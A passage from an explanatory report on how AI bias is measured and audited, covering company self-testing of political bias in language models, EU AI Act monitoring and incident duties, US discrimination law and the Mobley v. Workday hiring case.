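Companies have good reasons to do this work themselves, since they store the conversations and users may not want outsiders to read them. Publishing a low score doesn't prove that a company rigged the test. Anthropic's own test ranked two competitors above Claude.

But the company chooses the definition of bias, the prompts, the grader and the threshold, and can withhold a bad result. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* also notes from earlier research that model graders tend to favour their own answers. Political pressure gives companies another reason to look neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

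Using a competitor's model as a second grader is a useful check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company had GPT-5 grade 250 of its prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic investigated and found that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed even when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked. Llama's score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as bias. Two model graders can also share the same blind spots, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

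Users can judge the answers too. In research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Users' perceptions can reflect their own politics, but they don't work for the companies that make the models.

An outside auditor could avoid most of the conflict of interest without reading private conversations. The auditor would choose the random sample and write the grading instructions. The company would then run the grader on its own servers and return totals for each group. People could check the grader on conversations that users had agreed to share, though those users might not be typical. Much of the infrastructure already exists. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes using de-identified user traffic to estimate how often a model produces disallowed content.

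## Does the law make anyone look beyond complaints?

An operator that samples its own decisions may find evidence usable against it in court, so many operators won't sample unless a law requires it. Laws can impose an incident duty, which begins when someone learns that a system has done harm, or a monitoring duty, which applies while the system is in use, whether or not anyone complains.

The difference matters for the earlier résumé screen, which selected 50% of one group and 46% of another, because the employer has no incident to report until somebody compares the two rates.

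### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of duty. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include most AI for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the provider, and the organisation that uses the system the deployer. In the example, a software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

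Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority that enforces the Act. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Those laws include bans on discrimination at work, so a biased hiring tool can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

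The provider must report an incident once it establishes that the system caused it, or that a link is reasonably likely. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the report within 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and some other cases. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect them.

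Article 73 probably wouldn't require anyone to report the 46% figure. The deadline runs from when someone becomes aware of the incident, and nobody knows the rate until someone calculates it. Even a provider that knew the figure could argue that it showed no breach, because EU law allows an employer to justify indirect discrimination by showing that it used appropriate and necessary means to achieve a legitimate aim. The article also gives cautious providers a reason not to compare groups, since they don't have to report a breach they don't know about.

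The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". That could work for a fault that several providers or deployers notice separately. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports trigger individual investigations, and that no authority has a mandate to combine or publish them.

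### Monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 comes closer to what an auditor would want. Even if nobody complains, the provider of a high-risk system must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

A provider could do this by calculating each group's selection rate every month, which would soon reveal the gap between 50% and 46%. But it might be able to comply by tracking overall accuracy and software failures instead, because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the Act doesn't specify a method of analysis. The employer holds the screening results, and Article 72 says only that deployers may supply data.

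Other parts of the Act help but don't close this gap. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but a tool can pass that check and still treat a particular employer's applicants unequally. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is long enough for an audit done promptly, but the employer may have deleted the logs by the time an applicant sues a year later.

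### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements and changed several rules on monitoring and bias.

| | Original Act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements for hiring, credit and benefits | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
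| Template for monitoring plans | Binding, due by 2 February 2026 | Voluntary, due by 2 September 2027 |
| Who may use sensitive data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system |

Articles 72 and 73 formally applied from August 2026 because they are outside the chapter that the EU postponed. But the postponed chapter contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see which hiring tools the two articles could cover. In practice, both duties will probably start in December 2027.

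Many tools may be exempt even then. A system already on the market before that date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a screening tool in 2029 that is not subject to the monitoring duty because its vendor first sold it in 2027. Most vendors update their software often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

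EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including race, religion and health. The new Article 4a lets an organisation use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. The organisation must limit access, document why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

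These conditions also prohibit the organisation from sharing the data with other parties. Read strictly, that would stop an employer from giving applicants' records to an outside auditor, although the employer could run the auditor's calculations itself and hand over the totals. Sex and age aren't special categories, so an employer can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under ordinary data protection rules.

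Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but explicitly does not require it. An employer may now use data on race to calculate the 46% figure, but the article does not oblige an employer that would rather not know to do so.

### The draft European standard on bias

A European technical standard could supply the method that Article 72 lacks. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who chooses to follow it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

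The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government publication, listed it as under development, although a related standard on quality management had already been published. DIN, Germany's standards body, now lists an English draft dated November 2026. The European standards organisations can publish AI standards without a final vote if the drafts pass the public comment stage, called the Enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called this an exceptional measure and said they would address comments from the Enquiry in the next version.

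According to DIN's summary, the standard covers assessing and treating bias from data and design choices. It includes bias that the provider and deployer don't want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final version lets them choose the threshold, a provider could adopt the four-fifths rule, and the résumé screen would pass with its ratio of 0.92. The gap would be much harder to miss if the standard required selection rates and confidence intervals for each group.

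### Statistics in American courts

In the United States, Title VII doesn't require private employers to monitor their decisions, but it lets rejected applicants use the pattern of those decisions as evidence if they can obtain it. In a disparate impact case, a plaintiff doesn't have to explain why a hiring screen rejected each person.

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes the usual evidence of discrimination. Besides the four-fifths rule and significance tests, plaintiffs may use matched-input tests or regression analyses that compare people with similar qualifications. Courts also want evidence that the challenged practice caused the disparity.

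A court might still consider the gap between 50% and 46% too small to matter. More importantly, applicants have to sue before they can see the employer's records, and without those records they have little reason to sue.

Federal agencies used to reduce this difficulty. An applicant with only a suspicion could file a charge with the EEOC, which could then demand the employer's data. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to review their existing cases (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC closed its remaining disparate impact charges by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

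Another order, from January 2025, ended a programme under which the Labor Department had enforced equal opportunity rules for federal contractors since the 1960s. The programme was closer to a monitoring duty, because the department could examine a contractor's hiring data without waiting for a complaint.

Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, but they have lost much of the help they used to get from government investigators. They need that help most when no single rejection looks suspicious.

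### What states require

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, explicitly apply discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They don't require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer did, how good the test was, and how the employer responded to the results. The rules wouldn't make anyone calculate the 46% figure, though a plaintiff could use the retained records to do so.

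Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems regularly. The legislature delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect. The new version takes effect in January 2027 and concentrates on notices, explanations and human review. Those rights help people who question their own result, but they don't require a company to compare results across groups.

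Other states have mostly clarified who is liable. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City's audit law remains unusual because it requires employers to publish selection rates even if nobody has complained.

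### Mobley v. Workday

One complainant can sometimes bring a whole decision record before a court. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

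Mobley's hundred rejections can't show how often Workday's software rejected other people, but a plaintiff needs only a plausible allegation at the start of a case. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software.

In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join Mobley's age claim. That July, she ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features, so that their applicants could learn about the case. More than 15,000 people have since joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Without a lawsuit, a rejected applicant would have had no right to see Workday's customer list.

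In June 2026, the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) described the decision as a warning to human resources departments. The court has not decided whether any of the tools is biased.

The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and asked the court to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny reports its main arguments:

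- The classes would cover millions of applications to hundreds of employers over six years.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data.
- Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that the AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

The argument about different configurations has some statistical merit, because combined figures can mislead, as the pymetrics records showed. But an expert can deal with this by analysing each employer and job separately, which requires more data from Workday. The last argument depends on what Workday recorded. If it didn't log whether a feature scored an application, nobody, including Workday, can reliably measure the feature's effect.

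Mills reports that the court will hear Workday's request to break up the group bringing age claims on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, people would have to pursue those claims individually, and few would find it worthwhile. A judge might also limit each plaintiff to records from the employers that rejected them. Even if the plaintiffs defeat the request, the public may learn little, because courts often keep such data confidential and the parties may settle before trial.

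### How investigators built 15 cases

Chien and colleagues searched legal databases, agency websites and other sources for American cases of alleged algorithmic discrimination, and analysed 15 of them. Seven were class actions, government agencies started four, two were complaints to agencies, and two were other lawsuits. The review shows what kinds of evidence people managed to find, but not how much bias goes unchallenged, because it includes only cases that somebody brought.

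Some investigations began with a complaint and then examined the full record. In 2019, customers complained that Apple's credit card gave women worse terms than men. New York's financial regulator checked the complainants' cases, and the bank could explain each decision by factors such as income, debt or missed payments. As the résumé example shows, such explanations can't rule out systematic bias. The regulator also ran a regression analysis of the lending policy and found no unlawful disparity.

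Sometimes an applicant can run a matched-input test. The EEOC accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. One rejected applicant had applied again with a later date of birth and received an interview offer. A single pair of applications was enough because the software applied a fixed rule. One pair would prove almost nothing about a screen that selects 50% of one group and 46% of another.

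The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report their mortgage applications, including the applicant's race and sex and the lender's decision. In 2022, a federal agency published research that used these data to assess racial disparities in lending by credit unions, and plaintiffs cited it the next year in their lawsuit against Navy Federal Credit Union. If a mortgage lender approved 50% of one group and 46% of another, anyone could find the gap in the public data. Researchers would still have to check whether applicants' finances explained it, but they wouldn't need a complaint or the lender's permission.

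Allstate settled a case over insurance prices in 2007, but it hadn't recorded its customers' race, so the parties couldn't identify everyone the settlement might cover. When Meta settled a case over housing adverts, it agreed to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it. It measures race for this purpose with a version of BISG, which estimates race from names and addresses.

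Chien and colleagues identify five areas where research falls short of what investigators need:

- **Alternatives:** Many equally accurate models usually exist for a task, but researchers lack an efficient way to find the least discriminatory one.
- **Chains of systems:** A biased credit score can feed into tools for hiring, insurance and renting, and investigators can't easily measure how the bias accumulates.
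- **Measurement:** Methods for estimating the effect of a complex system, such as one whose behaviour changes over time, haven't proved themselves in court.
- **Incomplete records:** Most audit methods assume full access to the data, but an investigator may have only fragments of code and a few years of results.
- **Missing group data:** Investigators need to carry the uncertainty in estimates of race through to the final disparity.

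The first problem could decide the résumé case. Even if the employer proves that its screen predicts job performance, a plaintiff could win by finding a version that predicts equally well and selects the two groups at rates of 50% and 49%, if the employer refuses to adopt it. Finding that version requires the training data or a similar dataset. Research can only reduce the problem of partial records, because no statistical method can recover scores that a company has deleted.

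### Who can get the data without a complaint?

Regulators have the strongest powers. The 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office, on its own initiative, demand access to some systems, inspect premises and order companies to preserve data. These powers cover AI systems on the largest online platforms and most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The national authority would be responsible for a résumé screen built on another company's model.

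European equality bodies can act without a complaint too. EU directives adopted in 2024 gave member states until June 2026 to let these bodies open inquiries on their own initiative if they think a breach of equal treatment law may have occurred. A matched-input test by journalists or campaigners could give them grounds for an inquiry. In the United States, an EEOC commissioner can file a charge without a complaint from a worker, but the agency has stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, so this power is currently of little use for them.

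Article 77 of the AI Act helps equality bodies and other rights authorities get documents that companies keep under the Act. Since July 2026, their requests have gone through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. If a company never compared its selection rates, no document will show that comparison. The Act then allows the rights authority to ask for a technical test of the system.

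Researchers have fewer options. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks that include discrimination. This data could cover many more adverts than outside tests like those of Facebook's job adverts. The Act doesn't give researchers access to an employer's own résumé screen. For that, they usually need a contract like the one with pymetrics, which a company with something to hide is unlikely to sign.

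### Operators' objections to measuring bias

Privacy is the most serious objection to wider data collection, because a file that links applicants' names to their race or health could do great damage if it leaked. In January 2026, two EU data protection bodies advised organisations to use such data for bias detection only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The risk of a leak is a good reason to strictly limit who holds the data, but a weaker reason to avoid audits, because an auditor needs only group totals, which cryptography can produce without exposing individuals.

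Operators also object that audits would reveal trade secrets. This is reasonable if an auditor wants a model's code or training data, but a competitor could learn very little about how the model works from a table of selection rates. American mortgage lenders have reported far more detailed data for decades. When an investigator needs the model, a court or regulator can restrict who sees it.

The hardest objection to answer is that measuring bias creates liability. The measurements can become evidence for a future plaintiff, and an employer that changes its decisions to close a gap it has found could face a claim from the other group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than Black firefighters. But the Court also said that an employer may consider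 how to make a test fair before using it, so improving the next version of a screen is legally safer than reversing past results.

An employer that doesn't test its system for bias can still be liable for disparate impact, which doesn't depend on what the employer knew. But not testing makes a lawsuit less likely, and the harm can continue. Lawmakers can change this incentive to avoid testing with a safe harbour, a rule that protects organisations that test their systems and fix what they find. Colorado's original law would have given companies a defence if they discovered and corrected a violation themselves and followed a recognised risk management framework. California's rules offer less certainty, because good testing may help an employer's defence but doesn't guarantee its success.

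Under an older American rule, lenders can keep the results of some voluntary tests for discrimination out of court if they take corrective action when they find a likely violation. The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending matched pairs of fictitious customers to a branch, and not analyses of existing loan files. A lender can therefore protect the results of a matched-input test, but not the comparison of approval rates that would reveal a gap of 50% to 46%.

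A safe harbour could cover that comparison without cancelling the claims of people the system has already harmed. For example, the law could keep an operator's analysis out of court for six months while the operator corrects the system, but still let plaintiffs obtain the underlying decisions and analyse them independently. If the protection had no deadline, an operator could measure a disparity every year, keep the results secret and change nothing.
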